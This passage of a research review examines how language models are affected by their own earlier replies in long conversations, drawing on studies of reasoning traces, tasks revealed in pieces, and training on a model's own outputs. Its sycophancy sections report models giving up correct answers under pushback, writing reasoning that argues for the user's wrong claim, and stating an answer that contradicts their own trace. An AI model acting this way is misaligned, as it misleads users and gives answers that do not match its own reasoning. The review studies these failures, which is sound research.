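The other two are harder to set up. In the second row, the planted reasoning has to lead to the planted answer, because correct steps that end in a wrong total would test how the model handles a contradiction. Even in the adding task, a wrong total can come from looking up the wrong number or from adding wrongly, and these errors might have different effects. In the third row, the model might stop reasoning when its old traces disappear, as Gemma did. The researchers could prevent this by writing the first words of its reasoning on every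 turn.

### Keeping or dropping old reasoning

The closest study to this experiment compares keeping and dropping reasoning traces, but doesn't plant any errors. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran eight open reasoning models on up to 794 tasks from a public benchmark of tool use, with two to eight user turns per task. They kept or dropped the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and always kept its actions, the tool results and its reasoning on the current turn. The table shows the percentage of sessions that succeeded over three runs.

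| Model | Old reasoning kept | Old reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Dropping the old traces made little difference for the Qwen3 models, the family in Sinha and colleagues' test. The largest change was a gain of 3.1 points for the 14B model. Most of the Qwen3 sessions failed even with the traces in place, so the traces presumably contained plenty of mistakes. The small effect of removing them therefore counts somewhat against deletion as the reason Qwen3 resists its own errors. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a session can fail for reasons unrelated to faulty reasoning on an earlier turn.

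Li, Jia and colleagues also deleted different shares of Qwen3-32B's old reasoning on 200 of the tasks. The success rate was 56.5% with all of the reasoning kept, 55.0% with all of it removed, and between 53.0% and 56.0% with part of it removed. The model either didn't need its old reasoning or could reconstruct it. Reconstruction can take many extra tool calls. On one task, Qwen3-8B needed 6 calls with its reasoning kept and 410 with it dropped.

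Without its old reasoning, Baichuan-M2-32B lost almost all its ability to do the tasks. In one session, it made four calls and finished correctly when it kept the old reasoning, but stopped after one call when it didn't. Li, Jia and colleagues think the old traces keep such a model on track, and that it fails more from losing its train of thought than from missing facts. Another possibility is that Baichuan, like Gemma, copies the form of its earlier turns and reasons badly when those turns contain no reasoning. Either way, deleting old traces to stop errors from spreading could make a model that depends on them fail at its tasks.

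Model size doesn't determine the damage, since the three models with 32 billion parameters lost between 0 and 51 points. Deleting reasoning from only some turns can also make a model repeat itself more. When the software deleted reasoning from only the first 40% of turns, R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical tool call in 66.4% of sessions, compared with 16.8% when it kept all its reasoning and 22.7% when it lost the reasoning from every earlier turn.

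*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that Qwen3 models did about 2% to 5% better on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark when they could see their old reasoning. This disagrees with Li, Jia and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, whose confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 2.2 points. The two studies used different software to run the models, so whether such a small effect is positive or negative may depend on the set-up.

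A model can also copy earlier reasoning that stays in its context. *Think or Remember* (2026) paired runs of Qwen3.7-Plus in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. One run in each pair kept earlier reasoning and the other dropped it. In one run that kept it, the model wrote the same 371-token block of reasoning at calls 60 and 66, including a plan to move a cup to the sewer. In the matching run without earlier reasoning, it wrote two different blocks.

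This case was picked as an illustration. Across all 159 pairs, the two conditions did about equally well, with 91 successes for runs that kept their reasoning and 87 for the others. Keeping the reasoning took 19% more calls. The paper leaves this comparison out of its main analysis.

Companies also disagree about what to do with old traces. According to Li, Jia and colleagues, OpenAI recommends carrying them forward, Google warns that Gemini may do worse without them, and DeepSeek advises developers to discard them. They list Anthropic as stripping old traces, but Anthropic's newer models keep them by default. So not every deployed assistant gets the fresh start that might protect Qwen3.

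### Reasoning models on tasks revealed in pieces

Laban and colleagues included two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to see whether extra thinking helps when information arrives over several turns. It didn't help, as o3 kept 64% of its FULL performance in SHARDED and R1 kept 61%, while the other thirteen models averaged 61%.

| Task | o3, FULL | o3, SHARDED | R1, FULL | R1, SHARDED |
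|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 86.4 | 53.0 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Database queries | 92.0 | 35.4 | 92.1 | 31.5 |
| Tool calls | 89.8 | 60.2 | 97.0 | 47.5 |
| Table captions | 40.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| School maths | 81.6 | 63.1 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| Summaries | 30.7 | 26.5 | 26.1 | 17.2 |

Both models could solve the problems from the separate pieces. When all the pieces came in one message (CONCAT), o3 reached 98% of its FULL score, and R1 scored slightly above its own. If they had reread the user's messages on the last turn and answered from those alone, their SHARDED scores should have been much closer to their CONCAT scores.

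Laban and colleagues think reasoning may even add to the problem. The reasoning models' replies were about a third longer than the other models', and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. In later turns, the model can then treat its own assumptions as something the user asked for.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with current models and found the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. These figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from reasoning, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

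The replay experiments by Li and colleagues provide little evidence about reasoning. They included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, which also did worse in SHARDED, but Li and colleagues don't specify whether the models reasoned. They also limited each output to 1,000 tokens, which leaves little room for a long reasoning trace.

### Why a sum is easier to protect than a request

In the adding task, an earlier error has few ways to mislead the model. The rule is the same on every turn, the prompt illustrates it with examples, and the dictionary of values stays in view. The earlier replies contain only numbers, and no user insists that a wrong total is right. A wrong total can lead the model to answer carelessly, but it can't change the model's understanding of the task. With a reasoning trace, the model only has to look up one number and add it.

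In the snowball problem from the first section, a model answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting. If it then reasons again from all the user's messages, it might reach the right answer. But it might instead treat three hours as settled in its reasoning and try to adjust it for melting, which would not correct for the old answer.

Starting again doesn't always work, because the model may misread the same message twice, as could happen with the traveller's "Not before 6 p.m." in Morosini and colleagues' example. The model's earlier replies don't cause this kind of second misreading, since the model would make it without seeing them. Neither reasoning nor deleting those replies would prevent it.

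The SHARDED scores don't contradict the result on the adding task, because they reflect scattered information and fresh misreadings as well as the model's own replies. Reasoning might remove much of the harm from earlier replies and still leave a large loss in score. It might also not reduce that harm at all, because assumptions written in prose are harder to set aside than a wrong number.

Researchers could test whether reasoning helps by running the same model on SHARDED tasks with thinking on and off, both with its own earlier replies and with those replies blanked, as Li and colleagues did. If reasoning protects a model from its earlier replies, blanking them should help much less with thinking on. The output limit would have to be generous, and each conversation would need several runs because many of the results change by chance.

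The same design could test character, for example by scoring tone or stated values at the end of a long chat. Sinha and colleagues compare self-conditioning to the personality shifts that other researchers have found in long conversations, but they tested thinking only on arithmetic. A reasoning trace might let a model recall how it is meant to behave, but it might also continue the conversation's tone, especially in assistants that keep old traces in the history.

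## Does reasoning stop a model from giving way when a user pushes back?

Reasoning sharply reduces how often a model accepts a wrong answer that it can check for itself, such as the solution to a logic puzzle. It seems to help less when the model was only guessing, and it had a partial benefit or none in tests on personal choices and values. A model may also use its reasoning to build a case for the user's claim, or reason its way to the right answer and then give the wrong one. The user's words start the drift in these experiments, whereas the model's own replies started it in the adding task. But once a model gives way, its concession becomes part of the conversation it rereads before each later reply.

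### How researchers measure capitulation

Capitulation means giving up a correct or justified answer under pressure that brings no new evidence. To test for it, researchers typically ask a model questions with known answers and keep only the conversations in which its first reply is right. A scripted user then disagrees for one or more turns without offering evidence. The flip rate is the share of these conversations in which the model switches to a wrong answer. Models also change some answers when a user merely asks "Are you sure?", so careful researchers measure that rate as a control.

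In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026), six models judged whether 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, were genuine. The user then either asked the model to reconsider, as a neutral control, or claimed to believe the opposite of its answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 changed 8.5% of its answers after the neutral question and 24.5% after the disagreement. It switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 18.0% of all trials with disagreement. Across the six models, this figure ranged from 13.0% for GPT-4.1 to 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3.

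These percentages are out of all trials, including those where the first answer was wrong. Since o3 was right at first in 73.5% of trials, it abandoned about a quarter of its right answers. GPT-4.1 abandoned almost as large a share (23%), and DeepSeek-V3 abandoned more than half.

Jittham also compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one from each of three companies. The reasoning models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 17.3% of trials and the non-reasoning models in 21.5%, which is not a significant difference. Among only the trials where the first answer was right, the gap is wider, at roughly 27% against 39%.

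The comparison is weak evidence either way. The paired models differ in more than reasoning, and the paper mentions that reasoning was on for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 but not whether it was on for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the third reasoning model. The figures are also inconsistent. If o3 changed 24.5% of its answers and 18.0% went from right to wrong, the other 6.5% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy should have dropped by 11.5 points. The paper gives a drop of 7.0, and the other five models show the same kind of mismatch. Spotting fake reviews is also close to guesswork. DeepSeek-V3 was right 51.5% of the time, where chance is 50%, and there is little reason to expect a model to stick to a guess.

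Pushback can help when a model's first answer is wrong, so some studies also measure a recovery rate, which is how often the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers but, under the same pushback, corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones.

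A low flip rate can also reflect stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for scoring a model that holds firm against empty pressure the same as one that refuses to update when the user gives valid reasons. Most of the tests below push only wrong answers or unsupported opinions, so they can't show whether reasoning also makes models ignore users who are right.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

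*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by testing Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. On each of eight turns, the user repeated the question with a different kind of push, such as "Most people disagree with this" or a suggested wrong answer. The study has no neutral control, because "Are you sure?" was one of the eight pushes.

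Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models with reasoning off, then retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. The user asked a neutral question, then pushed the same wrong answer, or the same opinion if the question was open, for three turns. They counted a conversation as a concession if the last reply endorsed the user's position and the first one hadn't.

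| Model | Questions | Gave way, reasoning off | Gave way, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General knowledge | 30.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harder exam questions | 37.1% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Logic puzzles, hard to check | 19.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Logic puzzles, hard to check | 12.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Personal choices | 44.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Personal choices | About 90% | About 90% |

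The fall from 19.2% to zero overstates the benefit for Claude, because the model reached its 64,000-token limit on 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations. In the conversations it completed under both settings, reasoning reduced concessions by 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 16.7).

The puzzles give clues from which a solver can work out, for example, who owns which pet. If the user wrongly insists that the Dane owns the dog, the model may need only one clue to refute the claim, or it may have to combine a dozen. Yang and colleagues computed the smallest number of clues needed to refute each wrong answer. With reasoning off, the eight models gave way in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16.

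They also used each model's first answers in other conversations about a puzzle to judge whether it could solve that puzzle. Without reasoning, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) about hard puzzles they reliably solved, and in 35.5% (114 of 321) about those they couldn't solve. Most concessions therefore came from models that didn't have a correct answer to abandon. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1% of the hard puzzles on the first turn, up from 24.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved every one it finished, up from 69.9%.

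This is the best evidence that reasoning protects a model by letting it check the user's claim. It also means that reasoning helped these models mostly by giving them a right answer to defend, and less by making them firmer about answers they already had. If so, models should give way again on problems they can't solve even with reasoning. This test couldn't show that because the two models solved nearly every problem.

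The Qwen3 flip rates are a better measure of firmness because they count only conversations that began with a right answer. Some of the right answers given without reasoning may still have been lucky guesses.

Most comparisons between different models suggest that reasoning helps a model resist pushback. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) benchmarked 17 models and found that reasoning models generally resisted better. However, they often failed when they gave a long logical explanation without addressing what the user believed.

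In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman tested nine reasoning models with eight rounds of pushback, and eight of the models held their answers better than GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 was the exception, giving a wrong answer at some point in 347 of the 664 conversations that it began with a correct one. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 30 of 621. Both models reason, so a difference this large must come from something other than reasoning itself, probably their training.

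### Reasoning that argues for the user's answer

A reasoning trace can also supply arguments for giving way. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had six models answer questions either directly or step by step. Each question included a wrong suggestion, presented as the user's own opinion or as the view of an authority such as a Stanford professor. The table shows how often a model adopted the wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without one.

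| Model | User's opinion, direct answer | User's opinion, step by step | Authority's view, direct answer | Authority's view, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |

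Step-by-step reasoning helped five of the six models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. When reasoning pushed a model towards the user's suggestion, Feng and colleagues found calculation errors, invented facts and conclusions that didn't follow. On questions of opinion, the models tended to leave out the drawbacks of the option the user favoured. Reasoning traces written under pressure looked much like ordinary ones in length, sentence structure and sentiment, so a reader would have to check the argument itself to tell them apart.

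Feng and colleagues also used the internals of the three open models to estimate which answer each model was leaning towards at ten points along each trace. The leaning often changed, so the model had not settled on the user's answer before it began to reason. These models are now old, though, and in the main experiment the user's suggestion came with the question, so the models had no earlier answer to defend.

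*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether bad reasoning causes the concession. Five multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, did tasks such as reading a clock or interpreting a pathology slide. The user asserted a wrong answer to a question that the model had already answered correctly. Three of the five models also judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. The two nearly always gave way together, and their rates differed on average by only 1.39 points when the pressure came with the question and 0.77 points when it came as a follow-up.

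They then took the cases in which a model had given way under all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the pressure. They left the user's claim in place and let the model write only the final answer. This restored the right answer in 79.2% of cases on maths problems with figures, so the reasoning determined most of those answers.

On pathology questions, the same change corrected only 31.4%. Islam and colleagues point out that maths answers, unlike pathology answers, depend on a long derivation. Guessing may also explain part of the difference. The pathology questions were yes-or-no, and without any pressure the five models each got between 79 and 99 of the 150 right, when guessing would get about 75. Many of the right answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, and the reasoning behind a lucky guess gives a model little basis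 for keeping its answer. This would match the concessions that Yang and colleagues saw on unsolved puzzles.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Sometimes a model sticks to the right answer in its reasoning trace but gives way to the user in its visible answer. In one conversation from *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, the question was where tonsillar tissue commonly occurs, and the right option was C. After the user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and its trace ended on C. It then told the user that the answer was D.

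Li, Krishnan and Padman looked at the first wrong answer in each conversation that had begun correctly. With thinking on, the trace still ended on the right option in 50.7% of these cases for general knowledge questions and 50.0% for exam questions. With thinking off, the figures were 12.8% and 14.6%. A judge model read the traces without seeing the questions or the correct answers. When GPT-4o checked 100 of the cases with a right trace and a wrong answer, it agreed on 86, found 13 unclear and disagreed on one.

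They conclude that reasoning creates this gap between trace and answer, but multiplying the shares by the flip rates points to a different reading. On general knowledge, the model flipped despite correct reasoning on about 4% of questions with thinking off and 6% with thinking on. All other flips fell from about 26% to 6%. So thinking mainly removed flips in which the reasoning had also failed. Flips with correct reasoning stayed about as common, but with thinking on they make up half of a much smaller total.

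It is unclear what goes wrong between the reasoning trace and the answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman measured the probability the model assigned to each option letter right after its trace. In 84% of the cases they examined, the correct letter was the most likely, with an average probability of 0.82, yet the model had given a different one.

Some of these cases may be due to chance. A model's choice of tokens is partly random, so it will occasionally print an unlikely letter, and a study that collects wrong answers will include those. But the errors were concentrated in the turns where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter, which chance alone wouldn't produce. Asking the same question eight times without any pressure would show how often such errors happen by chance.

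Detecting the mismatch and having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace made things worse. Of the general-knowledge answers the method rewrote, it corrected 13% and turned 56% from right to wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman explain that under pressure the trace mentions both the user's option and the right one, and the rewritten answer often uses the wrong one.

Li, Krishnan and Padman's results seem to conflict with those of Islam and colleagues, who found that traces and answers rarely diverge. The two studies used different models and judged the traces differently. Islam and colleagues counted a trace as giving way if it contained a concession to the user, while Li, Krishnan and Padman looked only at which option it ended on. A trace that wavers and then returns to the right answer could therefore count as giving way in the first study but not in the second.

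The effect may also be specific to some models. GPT-OSS-20B, which also writes its reasoning in a separate channel, had a correct reasoning trace in about half of its flips on exam questions. Gemma 4 31B, which reasoned inside its visible reply, had one in about a fifth. These results rest on only 17 and 9 flips, respectively.

### Which kinds of pressure reasoning helps against

On factual questions, naming a specific wrong answer seems to sway models more than rhetoric does. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models gave way in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated their position, 12.9% when the user added a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority, and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective way to push every reasoning model. Claiming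 expertise without naming an answer was the least effective against most of them.

In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the supposed expert's endorsement of a particular answer added to the pressure on the models. Reasoning reduced its effect in the same five models, but most of them still adopted the wrong answer on roughly a fifth or more of the questions.

A user who argues is a harder case. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models were easier to persuade when the rebuttal included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. The model's own reasoning might expose the flaw, or the model might adopt the user's argument. The comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off used short pushes and fallacies, so we can't tell from them which is more likely.

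Reasoning helps least reliably when a question has no right answer, as with the personal choices in Yang and colleagues' test. Endorsing the user's preference there isn't strictly capitulation, but it does show how easily a model goes along with the user. Without reasoning, the eight models ended up endorsing the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 5 became more reserved and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed the same.

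With reasoning off, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's stance on contested political questions in 0.4% of conversations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 51.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to how developers train each model to stay neutral.

The clearest test on values found no effect from reasoning. *JaleesBench* (2026), which scores AI assistants on the quality of their spiritual companionship, tested Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 140 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on changed their scores by at most 0.04, well within the margin of error, and didn't change their steadfastness. The paper's explanation is that the models failed to recognize that the user's faith mattered to the situation, and that thinking longer doesn't correct such a misreading.

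None of these tests followed a model's character through a long conversation. Yang and colleagues also sent no system prompt, which a deployed assistant would normally have. The results therefore suggest that reasoning helps a model resist false claims it can check, but they give little reason to expect reasoning to keep an assistant's values or manner steady.

### How concessions can build up

A model that rarely gives way to a single push can still be likely to give way at some point in a long conversation. If it had a 3% chance of giving way at each push, and the pushes were independent, it would give way at least once in 22% of conversations with eight pushes and 53% of those with 25.

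In practice, a model's responses to successive pushes aren't independent. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, 84.0% of the concessions that lasted to the end first appeared after the first push, 9.3% after the second and 6.6% after the third. A model that resists the first challenge usually resists the next two, so compounding the first-push rate over many turns would exaggerate the risk. But results from three pushes are weak evidence of what happens over twenty. *SPINE* (2026) extends the test to 25 turns, with a simulated user who writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply.

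Giving way once may also make a model more likely to give way again. The nine reasoning models in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* flipped in 1,108 conversations. In 566 of these, the model stayed wrong for at least two turns before returning to the right answer. It made a single mistake and corrected it on the next turn in only 43. This would correspond to a low chance of recovery after a bad turn in the invented example from the first section.

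Self-conditioning would explain this pattern, since the model rereads its wrong answer and its reasons for it. So would continued pressure, because the user kept pushing after the model gave in. Researchers could separate the two by replacing the reply in which the model gave in with its original right answer, then replaying the next turn with and without reasoning.

Seeing its own earlier correct answer can help a model resist pushback, but not always. Islam and colleagues applied the same pressure either with the question or as a follow-up, when the model could see its correct answer and reasoning. Grok 4.2 gave way 36.9% of the time when the pressure came with the question and 10.8% when it came as a follow-up, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 40.1% to 51.2%. Deleting earlier replies could therefore make a model like Grok give way more often.

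After a model gives way, the conversation history contains both the user's claim and the model's agreement with it. Shnaidman's experiment suggests that taking the claim back won't undo its influence, so a user who suspects they have talked a model into something is better off asking again in a new chat, without saying which answer they prefer.

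## Why might training on its own outputs help a model?

A model that learns only from other people's good replies gets no practice at replying after its own bad ones. In the worst case, its errors grow with the square of a task's length, whereas practice in situations it creates itself can keep the growth proportional to the length. Researchers disagree about how close language models come to that worst case. Training on a model's own answers often uses single questions, which gives the model no practice with a history built from many of its replies. Almost all the evidence concerns task errors and general text quality rather than character.

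### Copying an expert

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a car in a racing game by imitating a human player. A good player stays on the track, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back onto it. After a mistake, the program may face a view unlike anything in the recordings, which makes another mistake more likely.

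Suppose the task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the program and the expert choose different actions, averaged over the situations the expert gets into. The program's expected total penalty is then at most the expert's plus *T*²ε, a result that Ross and colleagues credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 50, the limit is 2,500 × 0.01 = 25 extra mistakes, so a program that copies 99% of the expert's actions correctly could get half of the steps wrong.

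The program reaches this ceiling only if its errors fall in the worst place. Suppose it gets the first step wrong half the time but would copy the other 49 steps perfectly if it stayed on the expert's path. Its average error on that path is 1%. If it never recovers from a wrong first step, it makes 50 mistakes half the time, or 25 on average.

If the program trains in the situations that its own actions lead to, the ceiling on the extra cost falls to *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in those situations. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If a mistake adds nothing beyond itself, *u* is 1 and the ceiling is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 extra mistakes.

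The table assumes that the expert makes no mistakes and that each mistake costs 1.

| Case, with ε = 0.01 and *T* = 50 | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Copying the expert, worst case | 25 |
| Copying, 1% risk at every step, no recovery | 10.9 |
| Copying, 1% risk at every step, a second slip cancels the first | 9.4 |
| 1% error in the program's own situations, *u* = 1 | At most 0.5 |

The 9.4 comes from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for predicting sequences. The formula fits a program that has to alternate between 0 and 1 by looking at its last output, so one mistake makes every later output wrong until the program makes another mistake.

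The gap between 25 and 0.5 exaggerates the benefit of training, because ε is measured on histories without mistakes for the first ceiling and on the model's own conversations for the second. In the invented example from the first section, the model goes wrong on 2% of turns after a good reply but on 16.7% of turns in its own long conversations. To reach the lower ceiling, training would have to cut that 16.7% to 1%, which is much harder than reaching 1% on histories without mistakes.

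The benefit also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. If a model answers "three hours" too early in the snowball problem, a perfect assistant could still take over and answer "five hours", so *u* is about 1. If an agent has deleted the user's photos, no assistant can bring them back. In the worst case, *u* is as large as *T*, and the ceiling is 25 again.

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, runs the program and records what the expert would have done in each situation the program reached. It adds those examples to the training data, retrains the program and repeats. To use DAgger on a chatbot, someone would have to supply the right reply to every muddled conversation the model produces. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's replies. Another option is to let the same model stand in for the expert after reading a cleaned history, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026)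 do in *MAIGO*.

When a program learns by copying an expert, the gap between them can grow in proportion to the task's length rather than quadratically. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* for programs that minimize the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the expert's action. Language models learn from text by minimizing the same loss. The result holds if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the program can represent the expert's rule. Without further assumptions, consulting the expert during training can't improve on this result.

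Chat fits these conditions poorly, since people answer the same question in many ways. Foster and colleagues show that when experts vary, quadratic growth can return unless there is a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. They also think that training with access to the expert probably helps in practice, for reasons the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

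### Exposure bias

In ordinary training, a language model predicts each word from the words before it in the training text, but when it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier output. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called this mismatch exposure bias.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to close the gap gradually. For each word, the model randomly saw either the real previous word or its own prediction, with predictions becoming more frequent as training went on. On image captions, this raised the score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Using the model's own predictions from the start lowered it to 11.2, because an untrained model produces nearly random words. Mixing in random words instead of predictions gave 29.2,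 so some of the gain may come from training with any kind of noise.

Ranzato and colleagues objected that the next word in the reference text may not fit what the model has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method teaches it to write "walk" again. Their own method, MIXER, starts with ordinary training and gradually switches to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes freely and receives one score at the end. MIXER did better than the other training methods on summaries, translations and captions.

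Later work questioned how much exposure bias matters. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model continue Wikipedia text after either a real opening or one it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, real openings should have led to much better continuations, with the advantage growing as the opening got longer. With openings of 20 to 60 words, the scores for overlap with real text differed by 0.3% or less, and the gap did not grow with length. Shuffling the words of a real opening had a larger effect, with unshuffled openings scoring 6% to 10% higher, but the model still often wrote reasonable text after a shuffled opening.

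These results seem to conflict with those from the adding task, where planted errors clearly reduced accuracy, but the tasks differ in how much an error matters. A Wikipedia article can continue in many acceptable ways, so a slightly odd sentence does little harm, whereas a running total has only one correct next value. The experiments by He and colleagues also used small models from before the chatbot era and openings much shorter than a conversation.

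In the adding task, such training could remove only part of the compounding. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability *p* and never corrects itself. Its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*ᵗ, so a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of doing so for about 69 steps. Errors accumulate this way even if one doesn't cause another. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at individual turns also falls as the conversation goes on. Practice after mistakes could reduce the part of that fall that comes from earlier errors, but the 1% error rate would remain unless the model also got better at single steps.

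### Other people's mistakes and the model's own

A model might learn to recover from errors by training on someone else's examples of correcting them, without ever training on its own outputs. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model respond or continue. Fourteen open models that don't reason before answering were much worse at correcting the error in their own reply than in the user's message. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%, so a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

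Tsui attributes this to the training data. In several widely used fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. This suggests that a suitable fixed dataset could teach a model to recover, but the test used planted errors.

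In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training on a fixed set of corrections made a model better at correcting first attempts written by its original version, but substantially worse at correcting the ones it was now writing itself. Training changes the kinds of mistakes a model makes, so even its own old outputs can soon become poor training data.

### One answer or a whole conversation

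Whether training is on-policy depends on what counts as an output. In reinforcement learning on single questions, the model builds each answer on words it has already written, so it gets practice with its own mistakes within that answer. A long reasoning trace may contain many mistakes and corrections. But the conversation before the answer contains none of the model's replies, so this training doesn't teach it what to do with a wrong answer from three turns ago.

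| Training method | Earlier replies in the history | Reply that training adjusts | Practice after the model's own earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on written conversations | Someone else's | Someone else's | No |
| Reinforcement learning on single questions | None | The model's own | No |
| Reinforcement learning on one turn of logged conversations | Usually another model's | The model's own | No |
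| Reinforcement learning on whole conversations | The model's own | The model's own | Yes |

A model trained on one turn of another model's logged conversation may see mistakes in the history and learn to correct them, but they are usually not the mistakes it would have made. The user's messages also respond to the other model's replies.

Developers often train on single questions because they are cheaper to collect. *TurnWise* (2026) describes a dataset used in the post-training of Olmo 3, an open model, as primarily single-turn. The paper builds conversations with two to eight user messages. The last message comes from the dataset, and GPT-4.1 writes the others independently of one another. This avoids simulating a user, but the messages can't respond to the model's replies, so they never include complaints about errors or arguments with the model.

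### The simulated user

Training on whole conversations requires someone to write the user's messages as the model changes. Hiring people to do this is slow and expensive, so developers usually have another language model play the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the simulated user stays fixed while the assistant trains. For each task, the two models produce a group of complete conversations, and each conversation receives a reward. Training then raises the probability of the assistant's replies in conversations that earned higher rewards than the rest of the group. The assistant reads the user's messages and any tool outputs as part of the history, but it isn't trained to predict them.

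A simulated user that behaves unlike real people leads the assistant into unrealistic situations. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulator was a model told to play a person, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on real users' messages from WildChat. Two judge models scored each conversation, which had at most five user messages.

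In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which was no measurable difference. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are cooperative and predictable, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in maths and coding.

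Fine-tuned simulators often imitate people better than role-playing models do, but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) therefore adds reinforcement learning that rewards a simulator for both sounding natural and keeping to its assigned goal.

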